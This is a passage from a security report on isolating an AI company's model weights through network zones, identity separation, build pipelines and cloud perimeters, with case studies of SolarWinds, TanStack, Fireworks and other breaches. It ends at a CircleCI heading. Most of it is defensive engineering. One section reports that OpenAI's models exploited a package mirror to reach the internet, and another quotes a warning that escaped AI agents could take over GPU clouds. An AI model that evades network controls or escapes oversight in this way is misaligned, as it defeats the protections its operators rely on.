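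Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, at least six weeks after it began. The group, Midnight Blizzard, had read email from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. It was initially looking for what Microsoft knew about it. At first, Microsoft (2024) had no evidence that the group had reached production systems, source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to reach some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use passwords and other secrets it had found in the email, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft.

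The test tenant was separate from the corporate one, but the forgotten application connected them. A second factor on the test account would probably have blocked this way in, and Microsoft says its current rules would require one. PAWs and limits on where administrators log in wouldn't have removed the connection, because the application used its own credentials and no administrator had to log in. In the example facility, the equivalent might be a test cluster whose service account can still read the production checkpoint store. The company has to include such accounts when it searches for paths to the weights.

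The attack also differed from premise 1, which assumes it started on a machine in the corporate zone. The attackers started elsewhere, reached email in the corporate zone, and used what they found there to go further.

### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in late 2023, shortly before it discovered the attack. The first of four progress reports came out in September 2024. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) summarizes the April 2025 report, and a post with the same title covers the November 2025 report. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) has the latest figures, from July 2026.

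| Report | Unused tenants removed | Unused applications removed | Credentials isolated between environments | Logins that resist phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5.75 million | 730,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 6.3 million in total | – | About 94% | 92% of employees' office accounts |
| November 2025 | 560,000 more | 83,000 more | About 98% | 99.6% of employees and devices |
| July 2026 | – | 1.4 million | 98.7% | 99.97% of user and device pairs |

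By November 2025, Microsoft had removed almost 6.9 million tenants. Probably no one knew what was in all of them. In April 2025 it also reported that 4.4 million accounts used by production software could log in only from specific network locations. This combines identity with zoning, because a thief who copies one of these credentials can't use it from outside those locations.

The isolation figure is the most relevant to Midnight Blizzard because it measures the share of secrets that attackers can no longer use to move from one tenant or cloud to another. The share that still allows this fell from 6 percent to 1.3 percent, so if the total stayed about the same, the number fell by more than three quarters. Microsoft doesn't give the total, but if it were a million, 13,000 credentials would still cross a boundary. Midnight Blizzard needed only one forgotten application, so what the remaining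 credentials can reach matters more than how many are left.

The work is also unfinished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft still needs test environments, so it has built a separate set of tenants for testing and demonstrations, with strict access controls. An AI company can avoid much of this cleanup by giving every test tenant an owner and an expiry date from the beginning.

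### Costs, recovery and reconnection

A separate identity system means two sets of accounts, rules and logs. Microsoft warns of duplicate licenses, more approvals and security settings that drift apart. In its advice on adopting the initiative's practices, Microsoft adds that tenant isolation requires a good inventory and at first makes administration more complex. Users have to remember which account they are in, and some will choose the same password for both, which would undo much of the separation. Hardware keys avoid this problem.

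Separate identity systems make offboarding slower and less reliable. When a researcher leaves, the personnel department closes the office account, but the production account stays open until someone remembers to close it. Microsoft suggests automatically removing access when people change roles, along with periodic reviews. That automation would control production accounts, so the clean source principle applies to it. The example company could let the personnel system disable production accounts but not create, restore or otherwise change them. An attacker who took over that system could disrupt work by locking researchers out, but couldn't give anyone access to the weights.

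If the production directory fails, administrators may be unable to log in to the servers they need to repair it. An emergency account inside the directory works only while the directory does, so it helps with problems such as an outage of the second-factor service. Like the out-of-band gateway, the storage servers therefore need a few local accounts that work without the directory. The company should also practice rebuilding the directory from an offline backup. After an intrusion, it needs a backup made before the attackers got in, or it will restore their accounts too.

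Synchronization is the easiest way to lose the separation between identity systems. Many companies automatically copy users and groups from an on-premises Active Directory to a cloud tenant. If two tenants copy from the same directory, whoever controls that directory controls both. Microsoft (2026) warns that the compromise of one account can then spread to both tenants, and that a change to an on-premises group can grant access in production.

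Microsoft advises using separate identity sources for each tenant, with no trust between those sources unless the company explicitly needs it, and no account that synchronizes into more than one tenant. It also advises checking how devices are managed, because rules about which laptops to trust can rely on shared information. For a new environment, Microsoft considers it simplest to create accounts directly in the cloud directory, which also leaves nothing to synchronize.

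Ordinary requests, such as a researcher wanting one password or a manager wanting one list of staff, will create pressure to reconnect the identity systems. The example company should refuse to copy accounts and groups automatically from the office to the enclave. An administrator can create accounts for 20 researchers by hand in an afternoon.

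## Monitoring, build and deployment systems as bridges

Automatically copying accounts can reconnect two identity systems that a company had separated. Many other automated tools also connect zones, and some have far more control over the machines they reach.

Monitoring, build and deployment systems can become bridges, which are links between zones that the design did not intend or did not control. A conduit is a link with limits that someone approved and a device enforces. A monitoring product can be a bridge even if the company bought it deliberately and opened the firewall for it, because it may be able to do much more than the company approved. For example, a product approved only to read temperatures may also be able to run scripts as root.

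### Tools that reach every zone

Servers in every zone fail, need patches and produce records that investigators may want later. One tool for all the zones is cheaper than separate tools in each and gives administrators a complete view.

| Tool | Why it reaches every zone | What an attacker gains from its server |
|---|---|---|
| Log collector | Investigators need records from every machine | Old logs, and a chance to delete evidence |
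| Monitoring agents | Any machine can fail | Readings, or control of each machine if the agents accept scripts |
| Backup | Every store needs a spare copy | Everything it can read, and everything it can overwrite by restoring |
| Vulnerability scanner | Any machine can lack a patch | A list of flaws, and often administrators' credentials |
| Configuration management | Servers need consistent settings | Root on every server |
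| Device management | Laptops and workstations need updates | The power to install software or erase devices |
| Build pipeline | New code must reach the machines that run it | A way to add code to whatever it builds |
| Package mirror | Most software depends on outside packages | A way to alter packages that many machines install |

When a system connects two zones, which side can control the other matters more than which way the data flows. An attacker who takes over a log collector can read the text that servers send it, which may include carelessly logged passwords, but normally can't make the servers do anything. A monitoring agent might send the same text to its own server and also fetch instructions from it. The agent and the program that sends the logs both open their connections from inside the protected zone, so a firewall that checks only which side opened the connection permits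 both. An attacker who controls the agent's server can then run commands in the zone without opening a connection into it.

Backup is an exception, because an attacker doesn't need to control any machine if the backup server already holds copies of the checkpoints. The example company shouldn't let the office backup product read the checkpoints.

Logs also count as outgoing data. An NVIDIA GB200 cluster with 9,216 GPUs has 2,304 servers. If each server sends one megabyte of logs per hour to a collector in the corporate zone, the cluster sends 55 gigabytes per day, while RAND's suggested ceiling for the example model is 20 gigabytes per year. The company should keep full logs inside the cluster, in a store that nobody can edit, and send only short alerts to the office security team. These could go through a data diode, because an alert needs no reply. The flow table would need a new entry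 for the alerts.

### SolarWinds and the monitoring server

SolarWinds sold Orion, a widely used network monitoring product, and customers often gave it powerful credentials for their servers and switches. Attackers got into the company's build system and added a backdoor while Orion was compiling. The stored source code stayed clean, and SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual. It released them between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

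The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators. They pursued only a small share of the victims, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating its own breach. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which it also links to Midnight Blizzard.

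In the example facility, the management zone has no route to the internet, so the backdoor could not have received commands there. It would still have run on a server with access to most of the cluster. An attacker who wanted sabotage could have put destructive commands in the update itself.

### A backup credential and a remote-support tool

In October 2026, attackers used ConnectWise's Cloud Backup to enter the Microsoft 365 environments of at least 162 organizations. ConnectWise sells the product to outside IT firms, which use it to copy their clients' email, files and chats. An administrator at each client gives the software permission to read and write this data without anyone signing in. Zorz (2026) explains in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* that a single ConnectWise credential worked at every client that had granted this permission.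 The attackers went through the clients a few seconds apart and finished in under two and a half hours.

Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, the attackers had just spent four days guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations. More than 151,000 attempts failed. They did not have to guess the backup credential, and in some environments their AI agents went on to change groups and privileged roles, tasks largely unrelated to backup.

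A month later, attackers reached 288 devices at 48 organizations within 90 minutes through ScreenConnect, another ConnectWise product, which technicians use to control computers remotely. *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026) reports that ConnectWise traced the activity to RMM+, an independent extension that can run remote commands for anyone with its passphrase. Huntress, a security company, suspected that the attackers got in with stolen credentials or hijacked sessions, while Blackpoint Cyber found that the attackers' toolkit exploited a flaw that already had a patch.

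The malware also spread from infected devices to the computers of technicians who connected to them. An attacker on a researcher's laptop at the example company could therefore report a fault and wait for the help desk to connect. The help-desk laptop is the first step in the path that leads through password resets to the checkpoint store.

### Stryker's management console

Microsoft's Intune lets administrators control laptops and phones anywhere from one web console. On March 11, 2026, employees of Stryker, an American medical technology company, found that someone had erased their devices overnight. An anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Intune's remote wipe command. Another unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer, in an article reproduced as Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*,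 that the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a new one with the highest privileges and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Some employees had enrolled their own devices for work and lost personal data.

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) initially reported no malware, but investigators later found a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. Cybersecurity Dive describes the attack as an abuse of Intune and reports that Stryker told regulators the attack had materially affected its first-quarter earnings.

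The attack didn't affect the company's products, several of which run in separate Amazon and Google clouds. One of them, Vocera Ease, still relied on Microsoft's identity service for logins. Stryker says the attack didn't involve this component, but an attacker who controlled a shared identity service might have been able to reach the product.

A week later, CISA (2026) urged organizations to limit administrators' permissions, require phishing-resistant logins and have a second administrator approve device wipes, scripts and changes to roles. The approval rule would slow an attacker who has hijacked one administrator's account. It would do less against attackers who can create administrator accounts, as the attackers at Stryker reportedly could, because they may also be able to create a second account to approve their own requests.

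For an AI company, a mass wipe would be expensive but obvious. An attacker who wanted the weights would more likely use the console to install a small program on a few chosen workstations. The administrators' privileged access workstations therefore need a separate console that the office administrators can't open.

### PyTorch's build runners

Software teams use automated pipelines to test code and prepare releases. A runner is a machine that carries out the pipeline's jobs. GitHub supplies runners that it discards after each job, but projects can attach their own machines, for example to test on unusual hardware.

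In August 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan took over several of PyTorch's runners. They first submitted a correction to a typo in the documentation. Once PyTorch accepted it, they counted as past contributors, and under GitHub's default setting, jobs for their proposals no longer needed approval. Their next proposal contained code that gave them control of the runners.

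SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that a runner with the default setup isn't erased between jobs. The researchers could therefore wait for a more trusted job to arrive on the same machine, then copy its credentials. Credentials obtained this way gave them access to more than 93 of the project's repositories and would have let them replace PyTorch releases. As proof, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a release. They reported the weakness to Meta and published their account in January 2024.

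GitHub itself had made a similar mistake. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a misconfiguration that gave access to GitHub's internal infrastructure. An attacker could very likely have used it to put malicious code in the images for all of GitHub's own runners, so a project that rents GitHub's runners still depends on GitHub's security.

Private repositories don't accept proposals from outsiders, but an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can propose a change in the researcher's name. The pipeline will usually test that change before a colleague reviews it. If the test runner has a GPU in the compute zone and also prepares releases for the enclave, the attacker's unreviewed code reaches a trusted machine.

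### The TanStack release pipeline

TanStack is a collection of open-source packages for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, attackers used its release pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, without stealing a maintainer's password or publishing token. traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of the project's own account, shows how they got from a public proposal to a release.

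TanStack had an automated job that measured how proposed changes affected the size of its packages. The job had to run outsiders' code, so its author had restricted its permissions. Those restrictions didn't cover the cache, a store of downloaded files that speeds up later jobs. An outsider's proposal placed altered files in the cache. The outsider closed the proposal 42 minutes after opening it, but the files remained in the cache.

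Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files from the cache, and the malware in them took a short-lived publishing token from the runner's memory and used it to send packages directly to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The project's tests had failed, so the pipeline skipped its official publishing step, but the token was still valid.

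None of the weaknesses was enough on its own. The proposal could reach the cache, the cache could reach the release job, and the release job could reach npm. Each connection had a legitimate purpose. A diagram showing only the proposal and the release would have made the two look separate.

An outside researcher reported the malicious packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own and considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the project deleted its caches and pinned the outside components in its pipeline to specific versions. heise's *After cyberattacks* adds that only core maintainers may now change the automated jobs. The maintainers disagreed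 about whether to bar outsiders' proposals entirely, because many contributors start that way.

The malware stole cloud, Kubernetes and SSH credentials from machines that installed the packages. The affected companies included OpenAI and Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on the company's runners to 19:21, within a minute of the first release. Grafana replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used it to copy all the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

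The investigation found no unauthorized access to customers' production systems. That finding would reassure an AI company less, because its private repositories contain its training code. Grafana has since built a service that issues short-lived, narrow credentials, and it is moving archived repositories to a separate organization where automated jobs can't run.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror stores copies of outside software so that machines without internet access can install it. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet when a job requests it. Such a mirror connects to both the cluster and the internet, so the cluster's isolation depends on the mirror's security. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, a package mirror linked an isolated environment to the internet.

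The example company can avoid the live connection by splitting the mirror in two. The import machine in the access zone downloads approved versions and records their hashes, and a second server inside the cluster accepts files only from that machine. Researchers then have to wait for anything new, which will annoy them most during experiments.

A deliberate delay has some value, though. If the mirror held every new version for a week, the malicious TanStack packages would not have reached the cluster. A week's delay would not have stopped the Orion updates, which went undetected for about nine months. Delays also hold back security fixes, so someone needs the authority to let an urgent patch through early.

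### Common mistakes and their repairs

| Mistake | How it links zones | Repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-homed machine, connected to two networks | It can relay traffic around the firewall | Remove one connection and use a conduit | Some machines, such as hardware management servers, need both |
| Shared runners | An untrusted job can tamper with a trusted one | Separate runners for each level of trust, erased after every job | A shared cache can carry files between them |
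| Secrets in repositories | Anyone who can read the code can log in elsewhere | Short-lived credentials for each job | Malicious code can use them during the job |
| One deployment tool for office and cluster | Office administrators can change cluster servers | One instance per zone, with different administrators | All instances may install the same bad update |
| Temporary firewall rules | The route stays open after the work is done | An expiry date that the firewall enforces | People may renew rules without checking them |

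A company that finds a credential in a repository has to replace it, because deleting it from the current files leaves it in older versions. The company also has to find every copy, which Grafana's experience suggests is difficult.

The single deployment tool weakens the argument for zoning the most. If an office administrator's account can also install software on compute servers, premise 4 is false, however well the firewall works.

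Many deployment tools push changes by logging in to each server, so the deployment server needs credentials for all of them. In a pull system, each server regularly fetches its approved configuration from a repository. The servers no longer have to accept incoming connections, and no central machine holds all their credentials. But anyone who can change the repository can still change every server that reads it, so write access to the repository needs the same protection as root access.

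Running separate monitoring, backup and deployment servers in each zone keeps an attacker in the office network from using those tools to reach the cluster. The company then has more servers to maintain and more screens to watch. Separate servers don't help if the vendor is compromised and all the servers install its update on the same night. The company could update the office servers first and the cluster's servers a few weeks later, except for urgent fixes.

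**Signed artifacts.** An artifact is a finished file that a pipeline produces, such as a program or a container image. A signature shows which key was used to sign the file and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the file is harmless. SolarWinds signed the infected Orion updates, and Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that the malicious TanStack packages were signed too. They also carried provenance, a record of where a package came from, and that record was accurate because the real pipeline had released them.

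A stronger check is to build the same source code on two independent systems and compare the results. This would probably have exposed both attacks, because the malicious code wasn't in the source that maintainers had approved. The check fails if both systems use the same infected component. It also requires every build of the same source to produce identical files, which isn't the case for many programs.

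**Multi-party approval.** TanStack complains in its account that npm's trusted publishing has no review for individual releases, so any code in the approved job can publish. A rule that a second person must approve each release, enforced outside the pipeline, would have left the malware's request to publish pending. But approvers usually see a short description, and few will read the thousands of lines of code behind it. Someone who approves fifty routine changes a day will start to approve them by habit. The example company should reserve this control for rare and serious actions, such as releasing code to the enclave, wiping devices or opening a new route between zones. Both approvers should use dedicated devices, because an attacker who has compromised two office laptops could otherwise supply both approvals.

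## Boundaries on public cloud

So far, the example company has owned its servers, switches and cables. Many AI companies rent them from a cloud provider instead. The provider runs the physical network, the BMCs and the power supplies, and customers normally have no access to the out-of-band zone. Customers set the remaining boundaries in software, through the provider's website or programming interface, so anyone who can change those settings can change the zones from anywhere.

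### Accounts, projects and virtual networks

Each large cloud provider has a basic unit that holds a customer's servers, storage and permissions. Permissions in one unit don't extend to another unless the customer grants them there or at a higher level, such as the whole organization.

| | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Account | Project | Subscription |
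| Grouping | Organization | Organization and folders | Management groups |
| Private route to services | VPC endpoint | Private Service Connect | Private endpoint |
| Organization-wide rules | Service and resource control policies | Organization policies | Azure Policy |
| Boundary around data | Data perimeter | Service perimeter | Network security perimeter |

A virtual network, which AWS and Google call a virtual private cloud (VPC), is a private range of addresses inside one of these units. The provider's software separates it from other customers' networks on the same cables. Subnets and firewall rules work much as they do on a company's own network. A private endpoint gives one of the provider's services, such as storage, an address inside the virtual network, so training servers can load checkpoints without a route to the internet.

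Organization-wide rules apply to many accounts, and the administrators of a single account can't override them. For example, a company can forbid public storage in every account so that one careless setting doesn't expose a model.

### Two routes to the same checkpoint

Cloud storage keeps files in containers called buckets, which belong to an account but are outside its virtual network. By default, anyone on the internet can contact the storage service, which checks the credential attached to each request. A private endpoint adds a second route to the bucket, but the public one stays open until the company closes it.

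The provider's management interface is on the internet too. Administrators use it to create servers, change firewall rules and grant permissions, so it combines the powers of a BMC, a switch console and a storage administrator's account. A virtual network's boundaries don't apply to commands sent through the interface.

Suppose the attacker takes over the laptop of an engineer who administers the training account and copies the engineer's login token. From another computer, the attacker tells the storage service to copy the checkpoint bucket into an account the attacker rents. The service copies the data inside the provider's own network, where the example model's two terabytes would take less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. The data never crosses the training network, so the firewall there records nothing and the copy doesn't count toward the export machine's quota. The attacker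 could also take a snapshot of a training server's disk and share it with the outside account.

Premise 2 of the argument for zoning requires every path from the corporate zone to a protected zone to be a known conduit. On a public cloud, the management interface is one of these paths from the first day. The company can't remove it but can restrict who may use it, from which networks and for what purposes.

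### The AWS data perimeter

AWS (2023) recommends a data perimeter, a set of permanent limits on permissions that apply even if someone misconfigures an account. *Perimeter overview* describes a perimeter that allows access only if the company expects the identity, the resource and the network. The company's own accounts and AWS services acting on its behalf count as expected. Three types of policy enforce the perimeter.

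| Rule | Policy | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted identities can use the company's resources | Resource control policy | Strangers reading a bucket that someone made public |
| Only trusted identities can send requests from its networks | Endpoint policy | Malware on a server using the attacker's own credentials |
| Its identities can use only trusted resources | Service control policy | Copying a checkpoint into an outside bucket |
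| Its networks can reach only trusted resources | Endpoint policy | The same copy, started from a training server |
| Its identities can act only from expected networks | Service control policy | A stolen token on the attacker's computer |
| Its resources accept requests only from expected networks | Resource control policy | Requests from elsewhere, whoever's credentials they carry |

These rules prevent the stolen token from working on the attacker's computer. If the attacker works through the hijacked laptop instead, the rules still block copying to an outside bucket.

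The checkpoint bucket should accept requests only from the training network. AWS presents the perimeter as a way to stop employees' credentials from working outside the corporate environment, which includes the company's data centers and VPCs. Treating that whole environment as an expected network is too broad for checkpoints, because an attacker who hijacked a laptop on the office network could download the files to it and send them on from there.

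AWS cautions that a perimeter doesn't replace detailed permissions inside it. Service control policies also don't restrict the organization's management account, whose administrators can change or remove those policies. That account belongs in the highest administrative tier, and the company should use it only to administer the organization.

### Google's and Azure's perimeters

Google's VPC Service Controls lets a customer draw a single boundary, called a service perimeter, around a group of projects and choose which Google services to protect, such as storage. Requests to those services fail if they cross the perimeter, even with valid credentials and the right permissions. The customer then writes exceptions, which can require a particular user, device or network address. A trial mode records what the perimeter would block, so administrators can find the exceptions they need before enforcement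 interrupts anyone's work.

A service perimeter would block both the use of the stolen token and the copy to an outside project. But it covers only Google's services. A compromised server with a route to the internet could still upload a checkpoint to another company's storage, so the network also needs firewall rules for outgoing traffic.

Azure's network security perimeter groups resources such as storage accounts and restricts public connections to and from them. Its rules don't apply to traffic through private endpoints, so the example company must also control who can approve a new endpoint. Azure Policy can reject a storage account that is open to the internet, but it doesn't check each request to read a file. Azure storage accounts also have access keys that grant full access without identifying a user, and the company should turn these off.

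Google's perimeter is probably the easiest of these to check, because a single list shows which projects are inside. AWS supports finer distinctions, but customers have to build the boundary from several policies, and a missing condition can leave a gap. On Azure, the boundary depends more on configuring the network settings and permissions correctly for each resource.

These perimeters allow or refuse requests without counting the bytes transferred, so a researcher with permission to download results could download a terabyte of them. Enforcing a monthly quota like RAND's still requires an export machine that measures what passes through it.

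### The example facility in five accounts

In cloud terms, the example company could divide its systems like this:

| Account | Contents | Who can enter | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | Office systems and documents | All employees | No administrative role in any other account |
| Research | Notebooks and small experiments | Researchers, through a gateway | No access to the large model's buckets |
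| Frontier training | The trillion-parameter model's servers and checkpoints | Staff at enclave workstations | No internet route, and storage accepts only the training network |
| Logging | Records from every account | Security staff, read-only | Nobody can delete records early |
| Identity | The sign-in service and the rules for roles | A few administrators with privileged access workstations | A second person approves every change |

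Organization-wide rules would forbid the frontier training account from creating public buckets, internet gateways, connections to other virtual networks, or permanent access keys, and from sharing snapshots with outsiders. These rules apply even to the account's administrators, so an attacker who hijacks an administrator's access can't switch off the protections without also compromising the identity or management account.

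An attacker who compromised an ordinary researcher's laptop could read the research account's files and run small jobs. The researcher's credentials wouldn't give access to the large model's checkpoints from the laptop's network, even if someone had mistakenly granted the researcher permission.

The large cloud providers log administrative changes by default, but generally not each read of a stored file. An attacker could therefore copy every checkpoint and leave no record of the reads. The company should turn on detailed logging for the checkpoint bucket before it saves anything there.

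### OpenAI's research environment on Azure

The best-known public description of such a design is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). It describes research clusters that ran on Azure, where Kubernetes managed the jobs and Microsoft's Entra ID checked identities. The network blocked outgoing traffic unless the destination was on an approved list. Private links to Azure's services meant fewer jobs needed the internet, which kept that list short. Some riskier tasks ran in gVisor, software that adds a layer between a container and the server's operating system.

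OpenAI required more than one person to approve access to storage that held model weights, and the access expired after a set time. An internal service called AccessManager handled the requests. It used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles so that users didn't ask for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions. OpenAI also required several people to approve changes to infrastructure code.

The design restricted where data could go, but the post mentions no limit on how much could leave. It also allows exceptions, with compensating controls, when research requires them. OpenAI withheld its detection methods, so outsiders can't judge how well it would have detected a theft.

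An attacker can get around a list of approved destinations by exploiting a system on it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face intrusion, on May 26, 2026, OpenAI's models exploited the package mirror to send internet requests through it. It isn't clear whether this environment followed the 2024 design, but a default block on outgoing traffic wouldn't have helped, because the mirror was a permitted destination.

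Along with the tighter network isolation it announced in August, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent privileges and required stronger sandboxes for model-written code. A significant number of jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, stayed paused until they met the new standard. The 2024 post also covers at most part of OpenAI's current infrastructure, since Nanos and colleagues list the company among those that now rent from specialist GPU clouds.

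### Peering, roles and shared images

Separate accounts often need to connect, and each connection can open a path across the boundary between them. Peering joins two virtual networks so that machines in one can contact machines in the other by private address. On all three large clouds, peering doesn't pass traffic onward by default. If research peers with a tools network and the tools network peers with training, research still has no route to training unless a machine in the tools network relays traffic. For a single service, a private endpoint is safer than peering because it exposes only that service.

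A cross-account role lets an identity from one account act in another, even if no network connects the two. Companies use these roles for backups and deployment. If a build system in the research account can take on an administrator's role in the frontier training account, anyone who controls the build system also controls that account.

EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports on a 2026 breach at Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure. The attacker entered through a test environment, where a server that connects AI models to tools required no login and had full control of the cluster. The attacker then used compromised machine identities to reach parts of production, and a VPN key to connect to the database network. The example company can let production read from test environments if necessary, but it should never give a test identity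 a role in production.

Machine images are a less obvious link between accounts. An image is a template for a server's disk, and every server started from it gets whatever the image contains, including malware or a forgotten password. If the research account builds the images for frontier training, an attacker in that account can tamper with an image and wait for the next training run to use it. On AWS, a script that picks the newest image with a certain name but doesn't specify the owner may pick one that a stranger published. The frontier account should use only images built by the enclave's own reviewed pipeline, and refer to them by exact identifier.

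### The Fireworks breach

A company's cloud boundary also depends on the vendors that hold keys to it and on the providers those vendors rely on. Both dependencies mattered in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and customizes open models for more than 10,000 customers.

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, according to company bulletins summarized in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). The attacker had read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which contained API keys and tokens. Fireworks initially had no evidence that the attacker had reached models or datasets, but by November 9 its investigators had found that the attacker had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks linked the activity to a group that resells stolen access to language models, so thieves who aren't looking for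 weights can still gain access to them.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the second intrusion began on October 23, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) puts the number of files involved in the tens of thousands, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

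A hosting provider can typically restart a customer's server or reinstall its system, so an attacker who controls the provider's tools has much the same power as one who controls the BMCs. The customer's own firewall can't prevent that, but the customer can decide what the machines hold. If the development machines had held no customer data and no credentials for reaching it, the break-in would have harmed Fireworks' customers much less.

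The damage spread through keys that customers had given to Fireworks. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that an attacker used one such key to copy a storage bucket of records from coding agents. The key was read-only, which prevented tampering but not theft. A few records contained other credentials, which the attacker used to reach more of Cursor's tools and finally the marketplace that served the malicious Claude Code extension. Where its providers allow it, Cursor has since restricted more of its credentials to use from expected networks.

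Uber's case shows how quickly a customer has to act. According to David, someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's license data on October 7, a day after Fireworks began containing its breach. Uber's alerts didn't fire, and Uber cut the connection only when the vendor notified it on October 9. David adds that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all the customers' incidents.

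Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a more cautious response. The workplace software company disconnected from Fireworks on November 3, when only synthetic test data was known to have been exposed. Three days later, Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have reached customer data.

Fireworks' own repairs mostly increased separation. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November bulletin, lists narrower network paths, fewer high-level permissions and the move of some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection.

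Platforms that manage rented machines pose a similar risk because they hold keys to many customers' servers. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* covers unauthorized activity on NVIDIA's Brev development platform between October 4 and 20, 2026. NVIDIA replaced the SSH keys that Brev had set up on customers' machines and said it had found no evidence of misuse.

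### Specialist GPU clouds

Companies that mainly rent out GPUs, often called neoclouds, can have much weaker separation between customers than the large providers do. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that publishes ratings of GPU clouds. They looked mainly for known flaws and wrong settings.

Several faults were in the compute fabric. InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys, which work somewhat like VLAN labels. One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default one active, and a standard query returned 532 names and connection points, including those of other customers. On another cluster, the testers could find 80 machines on the fabric, although their own four servers couldn't complete a connection test with each other. At the same provider, a single key gave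 root access to every server in the cluster.

Shared management software caused worse problems. One provider ran several customers' jobs under the same Kubernetes control plane, with software more than two years out of date. From one rented account, the testers ran code in a second account they also owned. Another provider's monitoring dashboard showed each customer only its own data, but the dashboard's key gave access to every customer's metrics and logs.

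The network cards that separate customers can also be compromised. NVIDIA's BlueField data processing units often enforce this separation, but by default they trust the administrator of the server they are in, who on a rented server is usually the customer. An attacker who hijacks a customer's account could therefore reach the card that is supposed to contain them. Because the card has its own storage, anything the attacker installs there survives a reinstallation of the server and can still be present when the next customer arrives. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one exposed server.

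*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) mostly describes individual cases, so it doesn't show how common each fault is. It reports that every affected provider confirmed a repair or passed a second test. Still, simple checks found serious failures at companies that rent to banks and AI laboratories. The report also says that in September Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that AI agents that escape control might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

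Leading AI companies reduce their exposure by renting whole physical servers and generally limiting the provider's staff to read-only access. The example company should do the same, and for the trillion-parameter model it should rent an entire cluster with its own fabric and storage. It should require the provider to block servers from managing their network cards and to reinstall the cards' firmware before handover. Before copying any checkpoint to the cluster, the company should list every machine visible on the fabric and ask the provider to explain any name it doesn't recognize.

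## Intrusions that began with employee devices and corporate networks

The argument for zoning has four premises: (1) the attacker starts in the corporate zone, (2) every path out of that zone is a known conduit, (3) each conduit carries only its intended traffic, and (4) corporate credentials give no administrative power in other zones. Seven intrusions disclosed between 2022 and 2026 show how well these premises held in practice. None of the victims reported losing a large model's weights, but the attackers went after customers' secrets, backups, email and source code, which companies try to protect in similar ways to weights.

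### A contractor's password at Uber

In September 2022, an attacker logged in to Uber with a contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) explains that malware had infected the contractor's personal device and that the attacker probably bought the stolen password. Uber required a second factor, so each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted one.

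The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts, which gave them elevated permissions in Slack, Google's office software and other tools. They posted a message to the whole company and changed Uber's DNS settings so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image. A more patient attacker could have used those settings to send employees to fake login pages. The attacker also downloaded Slack messages and opened the dashboard where outside researchers report security flaws, though Uber said it had fixed every flaw the attacker could see there.

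Uber had seen no sign that the attacker reached production systems, users' accounts or the databases of payment and trip data. The crossing was therefore partial, and premise 4 may have held. The argument's conclusion was still false, because the attacker gained far more authority within the corporate zone alone than the contractor had. An AI company could lose many of its research ideas this way.

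### A stolen session at CircleCI

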